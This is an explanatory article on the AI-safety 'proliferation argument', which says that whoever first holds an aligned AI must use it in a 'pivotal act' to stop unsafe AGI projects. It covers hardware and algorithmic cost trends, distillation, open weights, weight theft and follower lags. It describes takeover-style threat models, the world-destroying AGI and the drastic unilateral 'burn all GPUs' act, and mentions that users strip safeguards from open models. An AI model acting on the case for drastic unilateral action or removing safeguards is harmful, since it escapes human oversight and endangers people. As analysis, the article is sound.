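# The proliferation argument: must aligned AI be used to stop unsafe AGI projects?

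## What does the argument claim?

According to the proliferation argument in AI safety, the first developer of a trustworthy and very capable AI would have to use it to stop unsafe projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Others can often build what only the richest laboratory could build some years earlier, because hardware gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. If the same holds for AGI, one careful developer does not make the world safe, because others will follow and some will be less careful. If one careless project is enough to destroy the world, somebody has to stop every such project. Proponents conclude that only a developer who already has a trustworthy AI could do this.

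The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk from smarter-than-human AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) listed 43 reasons to expect that such AI will kill everyone. Items 4 to 7 contain the argument in brief.

### AGI, alignment and the pivotal act

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work, though writers set the threshold differently. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and estimates a 50% chance that it arrives by 2034. Yudkowsky's argument depends on a higher threshold, a system with "the capability to destroy the world". A system that could replace most office workers might be far less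 capable than that, so a developer could reach the blog's threshold some time before the danger Yudkowsky describes begins.

An AI is aligned if it reliably pursues what its designers or operators intend. Yudkowsky would settle for far less. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He sets such a low standard to show how hard he thinks alignment is. An AI that meets it could still be very dangerous to switch on.

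A pivotal act is a single large action, taken with an aligned AI, that prevents others from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. A commenter in the forum thread *launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* finds it confusing that Yudkowsky has also used "pivotal" for the ways AI could destroy the world. In the conversations this commenter has seen, the word usually refers to acts that end the period of acute risk, after which random people can no longer suddenly kill everyone with AGI or a bioweapon.

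Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors that developers use to train AI. He says he does not advocate it. He chose it as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need, and because he knows of no real candidate that people can discuss politely in public.

### Items 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky argues in item 4 that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Over time, weaker and weaker actors, with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power, become able to build a system that destroys the world. If the powerful actors all hold back, he writes, they delay this but do not prevent it, unless progress in both hardware and software halts completely across the whole Earth.

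Here he also gives a number: two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five other actors can do so too. This was an estimate of 2022, and he offers no calculation for it. Elsewhere in the same list the next dangerous project arrives after six months, a year, two years or three years, depending on the example, so the figure is best read as an order of magnitude. MIRI later published a revised text of the list and left the figure as it was. (Researchers have since measured how long followers take to catch up with leading models, which gives the question a firmer footing than it had in 2022.)

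Item 5 concerns a developer who builds only a system too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is perfectly safe but does not prevent a rival laboratory from catching up six months later and destroying the world. The developer's caution limits what that developer builds but does not slow anyone else's progress. Yudkowsky's example of a rival was Facebook AI Research, whose leaders he accused of openly disdaining all talk of AGI safety. The name has dated, but the reasoning does not depend on it.

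He concludes from this, in item 6, that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it to carry out a pivotal act, and that the AGI must be powerful enough to do so. MIRI's revision calls this a "pivotal use" and opens the item by defining success in alignment as getting an AI to perform such a task safely.

In item 7, Yudkowsky denies that a weak AI could stop unsafe AGI projects. A "pivotal weak act" would have to be feasible for an AI too weak to be a threat, yet prevent every other AGI from destroying the world a year later. It would also have to be something people cannot already do without AI, since otherwise they could do it now. He thinks no act meets all of these conditions, because the people who want to build AGI do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as those who would try to stop them. Overcoming them takes abilities that humans lack, and an AI with those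 abilities is not weak enough for its weakness to make it safe. He adds that stopping one rival is not enough, since an open-source group might build AGI a year later.

These items come early in the list because Yudkowsky uses them to establish how powerful, at minimum, an aligned system must be. In most of the remaining items he argues that nobody is on course to align a system that powerful, so he is not proposing a plan for a laboratory to follow. The proliferation argument applies his reasoning about rivals to the case where a developer does succeed.

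### The argument in premises

Spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. One unaligned AGI of sufficient power can destroy the world.
2. The number of actors able to build such an AGI grows.
3. Some of these actors will build it unsafely.
4. Neither restraint, defence, deterrence, regulation nor the mere presence of aligned AI will stop or contain them.
5. An aligned AI could stop them.

Conclusion: whoever has an aligned AI must use it to stop the unsafe projects, and must do so early.

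Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, but some are much easier to check than others. Prices, chip counts and release dates are direct evidence about growth in the number of capable actors. The premise that some of these actors will be careless is a forecast about people and organisations, and the conduct of present developers is some guide to it. The premise that one AGI could destroy the world is the hardest to test, because a decisive experiment would cause the catastrophe. Support for it comes from reasoning about what a mind much better than ours at science could do, such as designing a lethal technology and persuading someone to assemble the first parts.

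Premises 4 and 5 are strategic, since they concern which actions would work against opponents who can respond, hide or refuse. Premise 5 is also partly technical because it assumes that someone can build an AI strong enough to stop the other projects and aligned enough to trust with the task.

The argument depends heavily on premise 4, which would be false if any of the listed measures, alone or in combination, contained the unsafe projects. Premise 4 is also in some tension with premise 5. An AI able to find and stop every unsafe project on Earth must be formidable, so a proponent has to explain why it could not protect people from the later systems instead. The usual explanation is that attack is easier than defence at this level of technology, which is a further empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

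The word "early" follows from the growth in premise 2. Each month there are more projects to stop, and some may by then have systems that can resist. The word "must" follows only with an added judgement that preventing the catastrophe outweighs the harm and risk of the act itself. Several critics of the conclusion begin their objections there.

### The time window

Suppose the leading developer is 12 months ahead of the next one and needs 8 months to verify that its system is aligned. That leaves 4 months to plan, prepare and act. In general, the time available is the lead minus the time needed for verification.

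The result is sensitive to both numbers. With a lead of 6 months, the shortest gap that Yudkowsky mentions, the follower arrives 2 months before the leader has finished checking. With a lead of 3 years, the longest, the leader has 28 months left after checking. He also estimates that five more actors would arrive within two years. If they arrived at even intervals, the first would come after about 5 months, before the leader had finished checking. That would be fatal only if this first follower were careless, so the lead that matters is the lead over the first unsafe project. The leader may be unable to tell which project that is.

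In the example, a leader who cuts verification from 8 months to 6 gains 2 months for the act but is more likely to deploy an unaligned AI, which could cause the disaster the act was meant to prevent.

The effect of a pause depends on who pauses. A leader who pauses alone for 4 months uses up the whole window, because the follower keeps working. If everyone pauses for a year, every date comes a year later and the window stays the same length. A shared pause can still help if alignment researchers use the year well, since better methods might cut the 8 months of verification to 3.

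### Does restraint stop AGI or only postpone it?

How much a general pause could achieve was disputed in 2026 on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky had first posted his list. A contributor reviewed the list item by item against the four years of AI progress since it appeared. The reviewer still agreed with most of it but was less impressed than expected, and thought that the predictions of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had replied to Yudkowsky in 2022, had held up better. Of the four items above, the reviewer objected to all but the one about weak systems. The reviewer complained that the term "pivotal act" suggests one dramatic deed, when AI might lower the risk in many smaller ways.

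The reviewer judged item 4 to be probably wrong, and cited Yudkowsky himself. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue for an international halt, which would make little sense if nobody could stop AGI. The reviewer also observed that the resources needed to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, had grown exponentially since 2022, and that producing and deploying such models required the close cooperation of many hundreds of thousands of people. States can easily find an activity of that size. A binding treaty might be politically difficult, but governments that were serious about it could hold AI back for more than two years, even as algorithms improved.

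A commenter replied that the reviewer had misread the item as saying that nobody could hold AGI back. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky said that powerful actors gain time by refraining from building AGI, but that somebody in some small country with enough chips will eventually build it anyway. The commenter agreed that a treaty would help a great deal. The plain-language digest *Summary of "AGI Ruin"* similarly says that if many organisations stopped work on AGI, progress would only slow down.

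The commenter's reading fits what Yudkowsky wrote better than the reviewer's. The item opens by saying that we can't just "decide not to build AGI", which sounds like a flat denial and supports the reviewer. But Yudkowsky goes on to say that joint restraint delays the time limit, and that it would be lifted only by a worldwide halt to progress in both chips and algorithms. That condition is severe, but he doesn't say it is impossible, and his side has since tried to write it into law. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose first article forbids the parties to develop superintelligence by any means or to permit work that materially advances towards it. MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed agreement includes limits on the computing power that anyone may use for training. The condition would be hardest to meet in countries that stay outside the agreement,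 because signatories would not have to enforce the ban on them, only to assist reasonable measures to do so, or at least not impede them.

The reviewer's point about state capacity still holds after the correction, however. Once both sides accept that governments could delay AGI, they disagree about how long the delay could last. A delay of two years would barely weaken the proliferation argument, while one of several decades might give researchers time to solve alignment without a race, leaving the first developer with much less reason to act alone against the rest. How long a halt could last depends heavily on how fast the cost of building a dangerous system falls, because each drop in cost would give inspectors more places to watch.

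## Why does AGI become affordable to more actors over time?

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 by 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) start from such cases and build a small formal model of how AI gets cheaper and who gains from it. Their model is the best support for the proliferation argument's premise that more and more actors will be able to build AGI.

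### Money into compute, compute into performance

A developer who trains a model turns money into compute, meaning the operations that the chips carry out, and then turns compute into performance. Pilz and colleagues write the two steps as:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Here i is the investment in training compute in dollars, b is the compute budget in operations, and p is the performance of the finished model on some hard measure, such as its accuracy on a test. The function f_h is hardware price-performance, which gives the number of operations that a sum of money buys. The function f_a is algorithmic efficiency, which gives the performance that a number of operations yields, provided the developer has enough training data. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the whole model in one line:

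p = f_a(f_h(i))

Developers who invest more can buy more compute, which lets them train better models. Over time, a given investment buys more compute as manufacturers make better chips, and a given amount of compute produces better performance as researchers find better ways to train. A developer who spends the same amount every year therefore gets a better model every year, which is the performance effect. The smallest investment that reaches a given level of performance also falls every year, which is the access effect. The two effects always occur together because they describe the same shift in the curve of performance against investment, which moves up at a fixed budget and left at a fixed level of performance.

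Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers: a company that spends heavily to lead the field, a firm with a moderate budget, and an individual. A model gains "Capability X" once its performance passes a certain threshold. At first, none of the three can build such a model. As efficiency improves, the leading company reaches the threshold first, then the moderate firm, and finally the individual. By then, the leading company's models are far above the threshold because it has combined the same efficiency improvements with a much larger budget.

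### Why a fixed threshold matters

For most commercial purposes, the performance effect matters more than the access effect, because customers want the best model and the biggest spender continues to have it. The proliferation argument, however, depends on the access effect. Suppose an unaligned AGI can destroy the world once it reaches a certain level of performance. A developer can build such a system once its price falls within their budget, however good the leader's models are by then. If the price keeps falling, every actor with any budget will eventually be able to build one, even if the leader is ten years ahead, unless the leader acts to stop them.

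Pilz and colleagues, like Yudkowsky, think that even if the leading developers held back, there would be a growing risk that somebody eventually builds an uncontrollable model. They add that a pause is likely to work only while few actors have access.

The claim that careless actors will eventually be able to afford dangerous AGI assumes that prices will keep falling far enough, which is not guaranteed. It also assumes that the level of capability at which a system becomes dangerous will stay the same, but a world with better defences might survive a system that would have destroyed an unprepared one. That level may also be hard to predict, because performance rises smoothly while particular capabilities can appear abruptly.

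### Ceilings and rising budgets

Pilz and colleagues start with a basic model in which every developer spends a constant amount and benefits equally from better methods. They then relax both assumptions, and also consider what happens when better performance stops mattering beyond some point.

Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has had almost no value since. When a task has a performance ceiling like this, the leader's progress stalls just below it while followers keep improving, so the lead shrinks. If the ceiling is below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, the proliferation argument fails, because nobody could build the dangerous system however much they spent. If the ceiling is above that level, the situation is worse than in the basic model, because followers still reach the danger level and the leader no longer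 has a much better system to stop them with. The leader would have to rely on running more copies of its system, which a large stock of chips would allow.

Rising budgets, by contrast, widen the performance gap between leading and small developers, because small developers can't increase their spending as fast. Pilz and colleagues report that AI companies increased their investment thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3. But the leader's spending doesn't raise the price that a follower must pay. It lets the leader cross the danger level sooner without changing when the follower does, except insofar as the leader's research also makes training cheaper for others. Rising investment therefore gives a leader with an aligned system more time to act before followers cross the danger level, but doesn't stop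 them from eventually crossing it.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

According to Pilz and colleagues, the price-performance of machine learning chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew about 40% a year. They add that specialised features, such as support for less precise arithmetic, raised it by up to another factor of ten.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Researchers usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, a factor of about 1.7 a year. It also observed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, as the equation above implies. For language models, the standard reference is *Algorithmic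 progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It estimated from more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 that the compute required halved about every 8 months. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, which people generally round to 3. The 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares the figure from *Ho and colleagues* with one of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a third of about 3. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the third comes from the price of running models.

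More recent work has produced higher estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on one capability scale by combining results from 38 benchmarks. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, the researchers had to know how much extra compute improves capability when the training recipe stays the same. Only three model families offered enough data for this, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each. The central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 6-fold a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The two older families gave 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gave 20, and the researchers could neither explain the difference nor find a strong reason to leave Llama 3.1 out. Much of the uncertainty in the estimate therefore comes from relying on these twelve models.

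MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, gives the highest of the main estimates. Scher distinguishes frontier progress, the gains that better methods bring to the best models, from catch-up, which is how quickly others can match a capability with less compute after someone first reaches it. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the capability is possible and can train on the output of existing models. Using models from 2023 to 2025, Scher estimated how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach each of a series of scores on a ten-benchmark index had fallen. The median across the scores was a 16-fold reduction per year, and his weighted average was close to 60-fold.

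As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese Qwen series. The later one came out about seven and a half months after the earlier one, used a tenth of the compute and did better on the benchmarks. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 40 in a year.

A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the method was unreliable because the rates for single scores ranged from about 2 times a year to almost 30,000. The commenter first blamed two models that used unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, but withdrew that point after Scher reran the analysis without them and got an average of 44 and, again, a median of 16. Another objection still stands. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, so later models may look more capable than they are. Even so, the commenter thought 3 times a year was too low for catch-up. The commenter's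 forecast for the following year implied a fall of about 13 times, and Scher's implied a fall of 20 times.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, and so misses later gains from teaching models to reason at length. Scher includes models that learned from other models' output, a technique called distillation, while the *Rosetta Stone* calculation is meant to exclude them. The estimates also depend on the choice of performance target, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains for image recognition. Better algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy enough that old methods could reach it with a little more compute, but all-important if it is so hard that old methods might never have reached it.

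Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter survey of the literature, found estimates that range, with their error bars, from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author guesses about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got only about 2.5, but his main source measures the compute needed to run models rather than to train them.

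Catch-up is the right thing to measure here because the proliferation argument depends on what a later project must spend to match an earlier one. It's fair to count distillation, since a careless follower would certainly use it. I would not rely on the figure of 60, given how much single models move the average, but the figure of 3 looks too low for this purpose.

### From a billion dollars to a million

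Suppose a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train today. If hardware improves by a factor h each year and algorithms by a factor a, the price after t years is $1 billion ÷ (h × a)^t. Setting this equal to a follower's budget and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = log($1 billion ÷ budget) ÷ log(h × a)

An actor with a budget of $1 million can afford AGI once the price has fallen 1,000-fold. With h = 1.4 and a = 3, the price falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, so this takes log(1,000) ÷ log(4.2), or about 4.8 years. The last column of the table gives the wait for a richer follower with half the leader's budget.

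| Algorithmic gain per year | Combined fall in price per year | Years from $1 billion to $1 million | Wait for a rival with half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (hardware only) | 1.4 times | 20.5 | 25 months |
| 2.5 times | 3.5 times | 5.5 | 7 months |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 4.8 | 6 months |
| 6 times | 8.4 times | 3.2 | 4 months |
| 16 times | 22.4 times | 2.2 | 3 months |
| 60 times | 84 times | 1.6 | 2 months |

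Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, but moving from the row for 3 to the row for 16 shortens the wait only from about five years to about two. The starting price also matters little. If the dangerous system costs $100 billion instead of $1 billion, the wait for the million-dollar follower at the 3-times rate grows from 4.8 to 8 years. Each further factor of ten adds about 19 months, so a mistake about the starting price changes when the follower can afford the system but not whether it eventually can.

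A rich and careless rival reaches AGI much sooner than a poor one. With half the leader's money, it needs only six months at the 3-times rate, the shortest gap that Yudkowsky mentions. Real followers may be slower, since the formula assumes that each uses the best methods available and starts as soon as it can pay.

The historical cases at the start of this section suggest that the slower rates in the table are more realistic. The image classifier's cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year, including hardware improvements, and Mosaic's claim about GPT-3 implies a factor of 3.2. Both cases are older than most of the models in Scher's data.

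### Do small developers gain as much?

The formula applies one rate of algorithmic progress to everyone, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) suggests that the rate depends on how much compute is used. The researchers removed recent improvements one at a time from a small modern language model to see how much compute each had saved. Most had saved less than half. They also trained models of different sizes using the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolated to the large models of 2023, their results imply a total algorithmic gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year, and 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) comes from two changes that help mainly at large scale. For very small training runs, the gain over a decade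 could be only 20 times, which is less than the gain from better hardware.

They conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones. This weakens the idea that everyone's models improve at the same pace, but a follower with a million dollars isn't small by their standard. If GPT-4 took a little over 10^25 operations and cost about $100 million, a million dollars bought roughly 10^23 operations in 2023, far more than the tiny training runs where they found slow progress.

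Another of their results poses more of a problem for the proliferation argument. A series of ever larger modern models seems to show rapid algorithmic progress when measured against the LSTM, but no progress when measured against an ordinary Transformer, because the advantage over the Transformer stays constant. The first dangerous AGI will presumably use the best methods of its day, so its price will then fall only through later improvements, which a high average rate of past progress doesn't guarantee. Scher's data count against a sudden stop, since the compute needed to match quite recent models kept falling through 2025. The Gundlach experiments were also small, so Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude to the scale that matters. The experiments left out post-training and did not test the effect of better data, which Epoch AI suspects caused most of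 the recent gains.

### Costs that the formula leaves out

A follower who can afford to train a model must also pay to run it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of running frontier models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models get bigger and spend longer reasoning. In Scher's Qwen comparison, the newer model was also more expensive to use, despite being cheaper to train, because it writes far more text before it answers.

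Looking only at training costs therefore makes a new capability seem more accessible than it is. But the price of reaching any fixed benchmark score also falls, by a factor of 5 to 10 each year in the same study, so running costs delay followers without shutting them out. Scher considers these costs minor for catastrophic risks and cites a case in which AI-written cyberattacks cost about $24 per success. His critic replied that running costs matter for tasks at the edge of what models can do. They would matter a good deal to anyone who wanted to run thousands of copies of an AGI for months.

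The costs of data, staff and experiments don't follow the price of chips either. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. If better data drives much of the measured progress, then developers are paying for part of what the literature calls algorithmic efficiency, and a follower doesn't get that part free by waiting. OpenAI's staff has grown by a factor of about 2.3 a year, by the figures Tadepalli cites, so the yearly gains in efficiency have taken a fast-growing research effort. Much of that effort goes into experiments, which need compute, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones.

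Suppose the billion-dollar training run also needs $50 million for data, salaries and trial runs, and that these costs never fall. After 4.8 years the final run would cost $1 million, but the whole project would still cost $51 million. A company or a government could pay that, but a small group could not unless it copied, stole or downloaded what others had already made.

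## How quickly, and by which routes, do capabilities reach followers?

A follower rarely has to develop a capability from scratch. It can read what the leader publishes, hire the leader's staff, train on the output of the leader's models, or download or steal a finished model. If it gets only ideas, it still has to pay for experiments and a training run, but if it gets the finished model, it needs only enough hardware to run it.

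### Papers, staff and the news that it works

Published research describes methods but omits much of the detail needed to make them work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep pace, points out that a follower who knew a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Most followers also need time to find out what works. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy a working method.

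Staff who change employers take knowledge that papers omit, such as which promising ideas failed, but they leave behind the data, the chips and the trained model. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral in France, but the richest laboratories attract more talent than they lose. According to Epoch AI, a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek in China.

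Independent rediscovery requires the least from the leader. Once one developer has shown that something can be done, others know their effort won't be wasted. Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, long before it published the details. Within seven months of the announcement, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. The team trained it for four weeks on 64 graphics processors, using roughly half of AlphaFold 2's compute.

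Something similar happened with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI previewed it in September 2024. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of results on a machine-learning benchmark, notes that DeepSeek released a capable reasoning model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. The essay also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement.

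A leader can stop publishing and require its staff to keep quiet, but it can't easily hide that AGI is possible once it sells the system or uses it for anything conspicuous.

### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation, or training on another model's output, passes on behaviour without the methods that produced it. DeepSeek's experiments with R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, give some idea of how much ability smaller models can gain this way. DeepSeek trained models from Alibaba's Qwen series on R1's output. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5%, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, even the smallest model scored 83.9%, against 97.3% for R1.

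Judging a distilled model by one test can make distillation look much more powerful than it is. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation lets a follower get close to a leader's abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Distillation also doesn't transfer some of the skill that reasoning models acquire through trial and error, so a follower still has to build practice environments and do that training itself.

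Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per exchange, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to distil R1. OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek in January 2025. In the peer-review exchange published with their R1 paper in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained some text written by those models.

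Outsiders can't easily settle these disputes, because the accuser holds the usage records and competes with the accused. Some analysts try to infer whose output a model trained on from the words and phrases it uses unusually often. Their analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's outputs to Google Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this evidence deserves, and also mentions suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

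### Rented access and released weights

Most people use a leading model by sending requests to the developer's computers, so they can use its capabilities without having a copy of it. The developer can watch what they do, ban them, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model.

None of these controls work after a developer releases the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Anyone with the hardware can run and retrain an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, stresses that the developer loses these controls permanently. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Safeguards hardly hindered the institute's own tests of two Chinese open models.

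Anyone who has the weights gets all of the model's capabilities, but not the data or experience needed to build a better one. Running the model can be cheap. In one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, a run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $85, and a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a somewhat weaker open model, cost $1.19 at list prices.

Whether a capability spreads through open models depends on a few companies, whose policies change. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. Baidu went the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example. If even one developer openly released a dangerous system, it would be available to everyone who could run it.

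### Theft

Followers can get a closed model by stealing it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the result is a set of files. A model with a trillion parameters, roughly the size of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a portable drive.

Restricting a release to approved users may do little to stop a model's weights from spreading. Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Because Meta had shared them fairly widely, the leak is weak evidence of how well a laboratory could guard a model that never left its own machines.

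A thief who steals a model's weights gets the same thing as someone who downloads openly released weights, and the stolen model may be an internal one that the developer never meant to release. Stolen training code is less useful, since the thief must still find the data and compute for a training run. A government could do more with stolen weights than a small group could, because it can afford to run more copies.

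Theft can greatly shorten the time window in the proliferation argument. A leader who is a year ahead of every rival in research loses most of that lead on the day a rival copies its weights, because the rival then only needs to get the system running. A developer that plans to spend months verifying its AI before using it has to keep it secure the whole time.

### How long do followers take?

The page *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's work on the subject, including results as recent as October 2026. The table lists these results alongside other measurements.

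| Comparison | When | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open and closed models, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
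| Models on one gaming graphics card and the best models anywhere | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and US models, general ability | since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The figure of 4 months depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day of the period, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the best model, open or closed, was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it re-estimated them many times from resampled results and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the comparisons. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the lag grows to 6 months.

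The gap in index points suggests an even longer delay. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes about 7 months.

Benchmarks can also make followers look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. In December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored 57.5% on the hardest part of GPQA, above the 54% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored six months earlier, which suggests a lag of half a year. But on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, Phi 4 rated below the GPT-4 of June 2023, which suggests a lag of at least a year and a half. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the real lag on consumer hardware may be somewhat longer than its estimate.

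AISI ran its own tests of cyber abilities. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 months earlier. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks on computer networks. In one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost 7 months earlier. AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It warns that these results don't show the lag in other capabilities.

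The lag of 4 to 7 months was shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open models from most of 2025. It is unclear whether the gap is still shrinking. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI declined to predict when open models would match them. A later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, The Decoder reported.

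A follower can have a short lag and still score far below the best closed model, because the lag only measures how old the closed model it has matched is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a different index, equalled a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60.

Still, open models have improved at practical work as well as on tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly.

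Other developers of closed models follow the leader more closely than open models do. Within nine weeks in early 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta each released a closed model that scored between 155 and 157 in Epoch AI's data. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. If developers were this close when one of them built AGI, and it needed eight months to verify its system, three rivals might match it within the first two or three months.

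### Five others in two years?

Nobody can yet check Yudkowsky's estimate that five other actors would follow the first within two years, but GPT-4 is a rough comparison. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and it was the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that threshold, including GPT-4, and another 22 that might be above it.

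The number of models exaggerates the number of actors, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. The list contains 12 separate developers in four countries:

- United States: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, NVIDIA and Inflection
- China: ByteDance, Zhipu AI and Huawei
- France: Mistral
- Saudi Arabia: Aramco

Eleven other developers had therefore followed OpenAI in a little over two years. The first five, Inflection, Google, Zhipu, Mistral and Anthropic, took less than a year, having announced models of this size by early March 2024. The fifth announcement came about a year and a half after OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. On this evidence, developers followed sooner than Yudkowsky estimated.

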